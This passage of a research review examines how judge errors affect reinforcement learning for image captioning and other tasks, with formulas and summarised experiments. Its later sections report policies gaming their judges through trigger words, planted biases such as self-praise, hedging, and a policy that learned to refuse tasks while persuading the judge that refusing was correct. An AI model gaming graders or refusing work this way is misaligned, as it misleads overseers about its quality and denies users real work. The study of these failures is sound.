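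The finding that whole-output scores made captions less informative has the best independent support, because the captions got shorter and their F1 scores fell. The evidence for gains in counting and spatial relations also doesn't depend on Gemini's grading. The evidence for fewer hallucinations depends on it much more, and the human audit couldn't show how many errors Gemini had missed.

### The stopping point and the cost

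The researchers compared all the models after 200 training steps because performance declined after that. If each step used 32 images, the policy had trained on only 6,400 of the 10,000 images by then, so the decline began before it had gone through the training set once. If the batch size of 32 counted captions instead, it had trained on 800 images.

Using the same step for every reward is simple but may not be fair. The difference-based rewards rose more gradually during training than the whole-output scores, so the models trained on whole-output scores may have peaked before step 200. It would be fairer to choose the best step for each reward, using separate images and a judge that took no part in training.

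Difference-based grading also takes more computation, because the judge has to write a record for every difference. With 32 images per step, 200 steps would require 51,200 lists of records, one for each caption. This computation is in addition to that of the 32 H100 processors that trained the policy. *ClaimDiff-RL* suggests using smaller judges or reserving the detailed comparison for uncertain captions, but doesn't test either.

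Some evidence suggests that a smaller judge can work. Liu and colleagues built Visual-ERM, a judge with 8 billion parameters, and used it to train a model that writes code to reproduce charts. The reward fell as the total severity of the listed differences rose. This training raised the model's average score on a chart benchmark from 69.6 to 78.0. A reward based on a simple measure of image similarity raised it to 76.1, so the list of differences accounts for only part of the gain. The study doesn't compare Visual-ERM with a language model that gives the whole output a single score. Checking a copy of a chart is also easier than checking a description of a photograph.

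### Later work on claim-level rewards

There seems to be no published replication of the caption experiment. In the closest later test, *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to describe videos. As in *ClaimDiff-RL*, a Gemini model wrote the references and the fine-tuning captions. But a different model, Qwen3-VL-235B, checked the claims in the trained model's captions against the video, which avoids having the same model write the references and judge the captions.

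The CuRe reward splits a caption into claims and combines a precision score with a recall score. In the precision score, a claim gets full credit if the video supports it and the reference also contains it, half credit if only the video supports it, and none if the video doesn't support it. If five of a caption's ten claims get full credit and three get half, its precision score is (5 + 1.5)/10 = 0.65. Adding one more true detail that the reference lacks would lower this to 7/11 ≈ 0.64. Adding such details lowers the precision score whenever it is above 0.5. The recall score also limits the credit for extra details. Without that limit, the policy wrote correct but redundant details.

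Gao and colleagues compared CuRe with simpler rewards, starting each run from the same fine-tuned model. DREAM-1K compares the events in a caption with those in a reference description. In VCapsBench, a model uses only the caption to answer questions that people have verified.

| Reward | DREAM-1K precision | DREAM-1K recall | VCapsBench inconsistency (lower is better) | VCapsBench coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
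| None (fine-tuning only) | 31.37 | 38.75 | 16.81 | 77.51 |
| Whole-caption score | 36.53 | 38.35 | 15.65 | 77.27 |
| Plain claim precision and recall | 42.03 | 35.99 | 16.59 | 78.03 |
| CuRe | 48.21 | 36.26 | 13.78 | 78.60 |

Here the whole-caption score improved accuracy and hardly reduced coverage, so using one score doesn't always cause the loss of detail seen in *ClaimDiff-RL*. The two studies used different judges, prompts and kinds of captions, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

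CuRe did better than the whole-caption score on every measure except DREAM-1K recall. The plain claim-level reward had higher precision on DREAM-1K but more inconsistency on VCapsBench. So splitting captions into claims doesn't guarantee a better reward, and much of CuRe's advantage seems to come from how it combines the verdicts.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller advantage for itemised verdicts in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, a study of long image captions. They split human captions into claims and had a text-only judge decide whether the policy's caption supported, contradicted or omitted each one. Before training, 29.0% of the sentences in the final quarter of the 4-billion-parameter model's captions matched a claim in the human caption. Training with itemised verdicts raised this to 43.6%, while training with a single score for the whole checklist raised it to 42.1%.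 The single score thus achieved about 90% of the gain, although itemised verdicts led to fewer contradictions in the middle of the caption.

The judge in that study never saw the image, so the contradictions it reported include cases where the human caption was wrong. In two other methods, the judge also doesn't see the original material. In *MVRCap* (2026), the judge looks for contradictions between a video caption and a ground-truth caption. In *AVCap* (2026), the judge answers detailed questions using only the caption, then compares its answers with stored answers. These methods can reward captions for specific facts, but they don't test whether checking differences against the original material helps.

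The choice of test also affects which reward looks best. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) evaluated CapRL-3B, an earlier caption model trained with a reward for useful captions. It scored 12.6 points higher than its starting model on questions answered from the caption, but 16.6 points lower in a comparison based on preferences between captions. Its captions also averaged 403 tokens, up from 131.

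Ye and colleagues therefore combined rewards for accuracy, coverage and fluency in their own method, and withheld the fluency reward when a caption was much shorter or longer than the reference. A similar limit would be useful for the whole-output scores in *ClaimDiff-RL*. It would need no extra judge calls and would show how much of the difference-based rewards' advantage remains when the policy can't raise its score by writing very short captions.

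## What judge errors do to training

The caption experiment can't show how much harm judge errors do, because nobody knows which of Gemini's scores were wrong. Researchers can measure the harm on tasks such as arithmetic and programming, where a program can compute the correct reward. They corrupt some of the rewards on purpose, train a policy on them, and then test it with correct grading.

How much judge errors harm training depends on whether the policy can learn to trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the response is right, and *systematic* if it depends on something in the question or the response, such as a keyword. A policy can't learn to trigger random errors, and it learns to trigger only some systematic ones. Those lead to reward hacking, which can do much more damage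 than other errors.

### How errors weaken the reward

Suppose a judge passes or fails whole responses, and a pass earns a reward of 1. Let *ρ*<sup>+</sup> be its false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong responses it passes, and *ρ*<sup>−</sup> its false-rejection rate, the share of right responses it fails. A right response then earns 1 − *ρ*<sup>−</sup> on average and a wrong one earns *ρ*<sup>+</sup>. The difference is:

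$$J = (1 - \rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A perfect judge has a *J* of 1. At 0, the judge passes right and wrong responses equally often, and below 0 it passes wrong ones more often.

Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model judge with a false-acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false-rejection rate of 16.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematical problems. Right answers therefore receive an average reward of 0.838 and wrong ones 0.336. The difference, *J*, is about 0.50, half of what it would be with an error-free judge.

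GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves this difference unchanged. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation *σ*, so the average gap in advantage is *J*/*σ*. If half the answers are right, the gap is 1/0.5 = 2 with a perfect judge and 0.502/0.492 ≈ 1.02 with this one.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of GRPO with random judge errors. The model predicts that whenever *J* is above 0, the policy improves and eventually does as well as it would with a perfect judge. Errors in this range only slow training, and a *J* of 0.5 requires roughly twice as many steps as a perfect judge. The model also predicts that the policy learns nothing when *J* is 0 and gets worse when *J* is below 0.

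### When the reward adds up many verdicts

Difference-based grading adds up verdicts on many points, and the same arithmetic then gives a less reassuring result. Suppose a caption has *N<sub>k</sub>* points of type *k*, such as statements that could be false or facts that it should mention, and gets *x<sub>k</sub>* of them wrong. The judge reports a share *d<sub>k</sub>* of the real errors and wrongly reports a share *f<sub>k</sub>* of the points that are fine. With a weight *w<sub>k</sub>* for each type, the expected error total is:

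$$\sum_k w_k \left[ (d_k - f_k)\, x_k + f_k N_k \right]$$

The term *d<sub>k</sub>* − *f<sub>k</sub>* is *J* for that type of error, so each type has an effective weight of *w<sub>k</sub>* × *J<sub>k</sub>*. Suppose *J* is 0.88 for false statements and 0.25 for omissions. The default weights in *ClaimDiff-RL*, 1.6 and 1.25, then become effective weights of 1.41 and 0.31. The developer meant a false statement to count 1.28 times as much as an omission, but it counts about 4.5 times as much.

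Random errors in a pass-or-fail reward weaken the signal, but right responses still earn more on average than wrong ones. When the reward is a sum of verdicts, unequal error rates can make a worse caption earn more on average than a better one. More training can't fix this, because it optimizes the policy for a different goal.

The other term, *f<sub>k</sub>N<sub>k</sub>*, is the penalty that false charges impose on long captions when the score is a count of errors.

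Adding up verdicts also has an advantage over a single pass-or-fail verdict, since independent mistakes partly cancel.

### Experiments with random errors

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a Qwen2.5-7B model on mathematical problems with 40% of the rewards reversed, which gives a *J* of 0.2. The model's accuracy still rose from about 5% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for a model trained on correct rewards. But Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of the rewards were reversed, even though its *J* was higher, at 0.4.

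Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and reversed test results at set rates. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, did the same with several small models and mathematical problems. The table shows some of the final accuracies:

| Study | Policy | *J* | Correct rewards | Rewards with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 75.85% | 72.02% |
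| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.7 | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 0 | 20.8% | 13.4% |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | −0.1 | 20.8% | 0.16% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.3 | 52.76% | 52.56% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.3 | 52.24% | 24.87% |

Rad and colleagues' policy started at 12.8%, so it behaved as predicted for both positive and negative *J*. But *J* is a poor guide to how much accuracy a particular policy will lose. The last two rows have the same *J* and the same kind of problem, yet one model lost 0.2 points and the other lost 27.

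Some models may seem robust to judge errors because they need little information from the reward. When Lv and colleagues rewarded only phrases typical of reasoning, such as "first, I need to", and ignored the answers, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy still peaked above 70%. The reward may mostly have brought out an ability the model already had. Some of that ability could be memory, since a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could fill in the rest of the problem text for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60% of each. A policy that has to learn something new from its judge may tolerate fewer errors.

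### When a delay becomes a loss

The prediction that errors only slow training assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting from the original model. With such a penalty, the model stops changing when drifting further would add more penalty than reward. Judge errors reduce the reward gained from drifting but not the penalty, so the model stops closer to where it started. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that its final accuracy is then lower, however long training lasts.

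Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether more computation closes the gap in accuracy. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with deliberate grading errors and added computation by increasing the number of responses per prompt. The gap remained even with much more computation.

When judge errors slow learning, training longer can't always make up for it. The caption models in *ClaimDiff-RL* got worse after 200 steps, so slower learning would probably also have lowered their best result.

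### Which scores are wrong together

Two judges with the same error rate can have different effects, depending on whether their errors hit single responses or whole groups. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with three tests each. The reward was mainly the share of tests passed, much like a score built from separate verdicts. The researchers reversed 10% of the test results in four patterns:

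| Results reversed together | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (no errors) | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| All tests for all responses to a problem | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| One test for all responses to a problem | 0.893 | 0.881 |
| All tests for one response | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.852 |

Reversing every result for a problem also reverses every advantage. If this happens for 10% of problems, nine groups move the policy in the right direction for each one that moves it in the wrong direction, so the policy still improves on average. Errors that affect single responses instead mix up the ranking within a group.

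Judge errors also create differences where none exist. If all eight responses to a problem pass all three tests, a single reversed result makes one response look worse, and dividing by the small standard deviation turns that into a large negative advantage. The chance of at least one such error is 92% if the 24 results flip independently, and 57% if all three results for a response flip together. This could explain why independent errors did the most damage, though most error patterns had only one or two runs per model and the test had 90 problems.

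Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for all answers to a question together, which is the milder pattern of error. Their 72.02% result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a judge that misreads the awning in one caption and gets it right in the next.

### Why false acceptances cost more

Rad and colleagues also compared two judges with a *J* of 0.3. The policy reached 16.0% when the judge's only error was rejecting 70% of correct programs, and 14.6% when its only error was accepting 70% of incorrect ones.

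A likely reason is that most of the programs were wrong. Suppose 10 of 80 programs are right. The first judge passes 3, all of them right. The second passes 59, including the 10 right ones, so most of its rewards go to wrong programs.

The expression *J*/*σ* gives the size of this effect. The first judge passes few responses, so *σ* is small and the gap in advantage is about 1.58, compared with 0.68 for the second judge. These figures assume very large groups. In groups of eight, the first judge passes no responses about three quarters of the time, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. Averaged over all groups of eight, the gaps are about 0.75 and 0.60, a modest difference like the one in the experiment.

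The advantage reverses once most responses are right. If 70 of the 80 are right, the two judges' figures swap, and false rejections do more harm. Rad and colleagues' analysis of late training supports this. The share of wrong responses eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*² over time *t* if there are no false rejections, but in proportion to 1/*t* if there are. So the claim that false acceptances do more harm applies mainly to hard tasks and early training, at least for random errors.

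Systematic false rejections can also be fairly harmless, because a policy can learn to avoid them. In one of Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the grader rejected correct answers that contained a common marker for mathematical notation. The policy stopped using the marker and reached almost the same accuracy as a policy trained with a perfect grader.

If a judge often marks correct readings of shop signs as false, a captioning policy can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning signs. This would do more harm than the change in the arithmetic model, which lost only a way of formatting its answer, because the captions would lose information.

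False acceptances don't always harm training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with programming tests that some faulty programs could pass. About 8.8% of the programs earned a reward that they would not have earned under stricter tests, and close to half of these were actually wrong. But that share didn't grow during training, and Gupta and Joshi report a difference of only 0.20 points in accuracy on held-out problems.

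### Answer keys that contain a model's own mistakes

If the answer key for a question is wrong, it rejects every right answer, so *ρ*<sup>−</sup> is 1 and *J* equals −*ρ*<sup>+</sup>. If 30% of the wrong answers match the key, *J* is −0.3, and training on that question makes the policy worse at it. This happens even if the average *J* across all questions is positive.

Zhu and Kang (2026) tested keys of this sort in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. An earlier study had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the model's own wrong answers as the key and found little harm. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those "wrong" answers were right. Removing these left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

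Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answer keys rose. Averaged over five mathematical tests, it was 1.5 points lower than with clean keys when 10% of the keys were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all were wrong. With all keys wrong, the policy did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

The policy matched these keys easily because it already tended to make the same mistakes. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys, and its responses became less varied. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going very well.

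Real mistakes in answer keys do similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Five models trained on the originals scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected versions.

*ClaimDiff-RL* could have a milder form of this problem, because the judge may reward mistakes that the policy picked up from Gemini's captions. But the judge also sees the photograph, so it may notice these mistakes, which wouldn't be possible when grading against a fixed answer key.

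### How accurate a judge needs to be

Gupta and Joshi report a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The effect of judges with accuracies between 81% and 92% is unclear.

Random errors can't easily explain the lower figure. If half the responses in the accuracy test were right, an accuracy of 81% would mean a *J* of 0.62, and the policy should have improved slowly. So probably either the judges favoured certain wrong responses, as a wrong answer key does, or the policy learned to trigger their errors.

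The thresholds also can't serve as a general rule, because accuracy depends on the share of responses that are correct. If 90% of the responses are wrong, a judge that rejects everything has an accuracy of 90% and a *J* of 0. The 87% from the human audit in *ClaimDiff-RL*, which falls between the two thresholds, can't be compared with them because it seems to measure mostly whether reported errors were real.

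The choice of judge can greatly affect training. Instead of running tests on each program, Plesner and colleagues had a language model predict whether the program would pass them. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score rose from 0.487 to a peak of 0.704, then fell to 0.652.

Both judges recognised over 90% of the passes, but more of the small judge's reported passes were wrong. Each result comes from a single run, and each judge graded a different policy's programs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

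### Missed omissions and shorter outputs

Because judges miss omissions more often than they miss false statements, a policy can gain reward by leaving out doubtful details. No experiment has tested this directly, so the following calculation is inference.

Suppose the policy is unsure how many chairs there are. It can state a number and risk a penalty of 1.6 for a false statement, or say nothing and risk 1.25 for an omission. With a perfect judge, stating the number is better whenever the policy has more than a 22% chance of being right:

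$$1.6\,(1 - c) < 1.25 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c > 0.22$$

Now suppose the judge notices 90% of false statements and 30% of omissions, and reports no false errors. The penalties become 1.44 and 0.375 on average:

$$1.44\,(1 - c) < 0.375 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c > 0.74$$

The policy now earns more reward on average by leaving out any detail it is less than 74% sure of. The threshold would be even higher if the judge also penalized some correct details. The calculation ignores changes in the number of differences, which also affect the rewards in *ClaimDiff-RL*.

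Captions got shorter after training on whole-output scores, which fits this account, but the results of Gao and colleagues' video study don't fit it. Zhu and Kang's policies also wrote responses 5% to 24% shorter when some keys were wrong, but omissions didn't contribute to that.

A direct test would use texts whose missing facts are known, such as descriptions of a data table. A program would compute the correct reward, then hide a set share of the omissions, say 0%, 30% or 70%, and change nothing else. If the inference is right, the descriptions should get shorter as more omissions are hidden.

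### How errors change as the policy improves

A judge's error rates can change during training even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a caption model makes ten kinds of mistake and the judge detects seven. Training removes six of those seven. The judge now detects one of the remaining four, so its recall falls from 70% to 25%.

False charges also become more prominent. Suppose a caption has 40 claims, and the judge catches 80% of the false ones and wrongly charges 2% of the correct ones:

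| | False claims | Real errors reported | False charges | False charges as a share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 6 | 4.8 | 0.68 | 12% |
| Late in training | 1 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 49% |

The judge's two rates are the same in both rows. But late in training, half of what it reports is wrong, and the captions in a group differ less in quality, so chance plays a larger part in ranking them. This might be one reason the caption models declined after 200 steps, although *ClaimDiff-RL* doesn't test it.

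In measurements that Gupta and Joshi collect, a judge without a reference rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. If it also rejected 10% of right answers in both cases, its *J* would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. The judge's measured rejection rate for right answers was 49.0% on the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% on the easiest. These figures compare different models rather than stages of one training run.

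When a weak judge graded responses against medical checklists during training, the share of newly credited criteria that the responses didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, the share showed no upward trend. Another run used the policy's own most common answer as the answer key, and the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward rose throughout.

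### Revising an output on a judge's advice

False charges can do harm without any training, when a system revises its output in response to a judge. Kumar and colleagues tested this with instructions that contained checkable requirements, such as a word limit. The system wrote a response, received feedback, and revised it. A program then counted the requirements that the response met:

| Feedback | Requirements met |
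|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% |
| From a judge that hadn't seen the instructions | 70% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% |
| A correct list of the unmet requirements | 90% |

Feedback from the uninformed judge led to worse results than no feedback, and each further round lowered them more. A judge that knew what the user had asked for, but not the specific requirements, did almost as much harm. Results also got worse with a judge from another model family.

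This is probably because most requirements were already met. A judge that can't see the requirements will mostly flag things that are fine, and the system breaks them when it follows the feedback. A correct list improved on the bare request by only three points, so bad feedback could lower the score by much more than good feedback could raise it.

The results were weaker on two other tasks. In question answering, the answers also ended up worse than they started when the judge lacked the supporting knowledge, but in arithmetic the loss was small enough to be due to chance.

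Training is somewhat more forgiving, because charges that hit a whole group equally cancel out, whereas a revising system acts on every charge.

### Correcting for known error rates

The formula that corrects a judge's totals for known error rates also works on rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward *r* with:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

For the judge that passes 33.6% of wrong responses and fails 16.2% of right ones, the corrected reward is 1.32 for a pass and −0.67 for a fail. On average, a right response then earns 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67 ≈ 1, and a wrong one earns 0.

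In standard GRPO this changes nothing, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undo it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use Dr. GRPO, which skips that division, or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors.

If all prompts share one pair of error rates, the correction multiplies every advantage in Dr. GRPO by 1/*J*, which is about 2 here. A developer could do the same by doubling the reward's weight relative to the drift penalty, and so may get part of the benefit without measuring any error rates. At a *J* of 0.1 the factor would be 10, which would also magnify the effect of each mistake.

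With real graders, the correction raised the accuracy of two small models by 2.3 to 6.7 points on school mathematics and by 0.1 to 1.5 points on programming. The researchers estimated the graders' error rates from labelled examples, and they made the wrong examples by altering right answers. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot, and the true error rates can change as the policy improves.

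Another method needs only the false-rejection rate. Gupta and Joshi describe a version that estimates this rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second, smaller model. This version raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a grader rejected correct answers because of their format, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real graders.

Zhu and Kang tested this method with half the answer keys wrong. Even with the true error rates, it did no better overall than plain GRPO. The correction uses average error rates, so it can't reverse the push towards the wrong answer on a question with a wrong key, where *J* is negative. On the database questions, models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on repaired keys. Neither correction has yet been tested on errors that the policy learns to trigger.

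Corrections could be more useful for a sum of verdicts, where the judge's unequal error rates distort the balance between types of error. Suppose *J* is 0.9 for false statements and 0.3 for omissions. Tripling the weight of omissions, from 1.25 to 3.75, would restore the balance the developer intended, but it would also triple the penalty for omissions that the judge reports wrongly. If most of the reported omissions were false, as in the audit of commercial medical scribes, the policy would mostly be learning from false reports.

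## When the trained model exploits the judge

The corrections for known error rates assume that a judge's errors are random, but a policy can also learn to cause errors. Suppose a captioning policy occasionally writes a vague phrase, and the judge accepts it where it would have faulted a definite claim. That caption scores higher than the other seven sampled for the same photograph, so GRPO makes all of its wording more likely, including the vague phrase. The phrase then appears more often in the next batch and is rewarded more often. Once all eight captions use it, it gives none of them an advantage, but the reward still doesn't discourage it.

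A grader's mistake can be too rare to affect its benchmark score and still determine what a policy learns in training. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the grader accepted any answer containing a certain trigger word. The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. With a different planted trigger, accuracy stayed at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

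### Which mistake the policy finds first

A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, and a policy has to write a pattern before the judge can reward it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined both conditions in one number, which they call *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

*N* is the number of responses per training step, *p* is the share of responses that contain the pattern, and *a* is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. Their product is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of them and passes 30% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards, while one that appears in 0.3% and passes 90% of the time earns about 0.7. The policy should therefore learn the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is three times as likely to accept the second when it appears.

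Lyu and his co-authors trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematical problems, using a judge that compared its answers with the correct ones. They tracked 14 known kinds of answer that contain no real mathematics but sometimes pass. The untrained model wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses, too rarely for it to learn them in training. The researchers therefore planted them by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by answers of these kinds. They varied how often each kind appeared.

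The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of these runs and was the most frequent in only 2. The 12 runs started from three fine-tuned models, so they are not 12 independent tests. However, the policy also exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first in six later runs. Each of these had only two planted patterns, chosen so that one had the higher exposure and the other had either the higher acceptance rate or the higher frequency.

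Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before then. In the main runs, no model learned to exploit a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

A judge's general accuracy did not reliably predict whether policies would exploit it. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one of three.

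Blocking a known weakness didn't prevent exploitation. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues made the grader reject the pattern that had won before. Exploitation began with a different pattern, 10 steps later in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

The prediction covers only the first pattern, because exposure changes during training. Once one pattern appears in most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate. Only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can then become more common, and this happened in several runs. An audit before training would have underweighted some of these later patterns.

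### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

The researchers also compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty. In 7 pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and no pair showed the reverse.

The group-normalised advantage helps to explain this. If a share *q* of eight responses pass, each passing response receives:

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

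The 7 and 8 appear because the researchers' software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven for a group of eight. Early in training, the vulnerable judges passed 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. A pass therefore gave a response an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. On a hard problem, a response that uses the trick may be the only one in its group to receive any reward.

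Problem difficulty can also determine whether training makes a pattern more or less common. A pattern that the judge accepts half the time does better than ordinary answers on hard problems, where they pass about 21% of the time, so it becomes more common. On easy problems, where ordinary answers pass about 64% of the time, the pattern gets less reward than average and becomes rarer.

These were small models with planted patterns, and the hard and easy problems partly came from different sources. A larger policy might find tricks that nobody put on the list. Caption rewards are also fractions rather than passes and fails, so the formula doesn't carry over exactly. But rewards are still compared within a group, so a captioning policy is most likely to learn a trick on a crowded or blurred photograph for which all its honest captions score badly.

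### Exploiting a reward one criterion at a time

Splitting a grade into separate criteria doesn't prevent the trained model from exploiting the judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a judge that graded responses against a checklist. They added 0.5 to the score whenever a response had a particular irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. They also kept the score without this bonus, so they could see when the model began optimizing for the bonus instead of the task.

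| Planted preference | Task | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | health advice | 68 | 1.02 |
| Specific words | health advice | 91 | 0.91 |
| Specific words | following instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| A fixed format | following instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | health advice | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | following instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
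| Phrases of blessing | following instructions | never | – |
| A fixed format | health advice | never | – |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means it was equally common in both. The model took longer to exploit features that successful responses tended to lack, probably because training on the task was making them rarer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two unexploited features rarely appeared in the responses, which would fit the exposure rule.

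Exploiting the judge also made the models worse. On a health benchmark, training without a planted preference raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Ordinary judges have such weaknesses without anyone planting them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific checklists, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Three stronger models from different companies graded the same responses but never supplied a reward. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three stronger models rejected:

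| Checklists | GPT-4o-mini as judge | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Scientific | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two thirds of the apparent new progress was false. The real share could be higher, since a credit counted as false only if all three models rejected it. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

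The false credits were of three kinds, in similar proportions. The judge passed a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them (36%), credited something the response never stated (35%), or accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim (29%). Such a judge might credit one of the café captions with "three wooden chairs" when it mentions only wooden chairs. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions.

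A better judge also can't make up for a bad checklist. Gupta and Joshi report that even after training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, judges that didn't see the checklist preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The checklists mostly rewarded the presence of content, so the model learned to add more of it.

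### A judge that reasons can pass on its blind spots

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that reasons before it scores is harder to exploit. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges, some with reasoning and some without, to reproduce the scores from 0 to 9 that gpt-oss-120b gave. They then trained policies against the small judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

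Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up exploiting it. Scores from these small judges kept rising, mostly to the maximum of 9, while scores from the judge used for evaluation eventually fell. Using larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this.

With the reasoning judges, the evaluating judge's scores rose too, sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers inspected roughly 100 outputs from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had learned to refuse the task. Every output surrounded the refusal with text meant to persuade the judge that refusing was correct.

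The trick also worked on a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the result doesn't show that the trick would work on judges from other companies. Policies based on two other models scored lower on that benchmark.

Adding rules describing the trick to the evaluating judge's prompt didn't help it detect outputs that used it. With non-reasoning judges, neither a penalty for drifting from the original model nor checklists written by gpt-oss-120b prevented exploitation.

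A judge's agreement with the evaluating judge before training did not predict how policies trained on it would behave. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9, yet their policies behaved very differently. This seems to be because the reasoning judges had learned from the evaluating judge's own reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without it, policies fooled the training judge but not the evaluating judge. The small judges probably learned the larger judge's weaknesses along with its skill, so a policy that exploited one of those weaknesses fooled both.

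In *ClaimDiff-RL*, the overlap is greater, because the same Gemini model gives the rewards and counts the errors in the 160-image test. Nothing suggests that the trained captions contain text aimed at the judge, which a person reading them would quickly notice. A subtler habit, such as describing signs in a way that Gemini tends to accept, would be much harder to spot.

### How a policy could exploit a list of differences

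Difference-based grading has its own weaknesses. For most of them, the formulas show that exploiting the weakness could increase a captioning policy's reward, but nobody has shown that a policy learned to do so.

| Behaviour | Why it could raise the reward | What researchers have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | A vague claim is harder to fault | The policy hedged about twice as often without the penalty |
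| Adding safe detail | The judge may record omissions by the reference | The relative reward produced the longest captions, but nobody measured padding |
| Diluting errors | Harmless differences lengthen the list | No measurement in captions |
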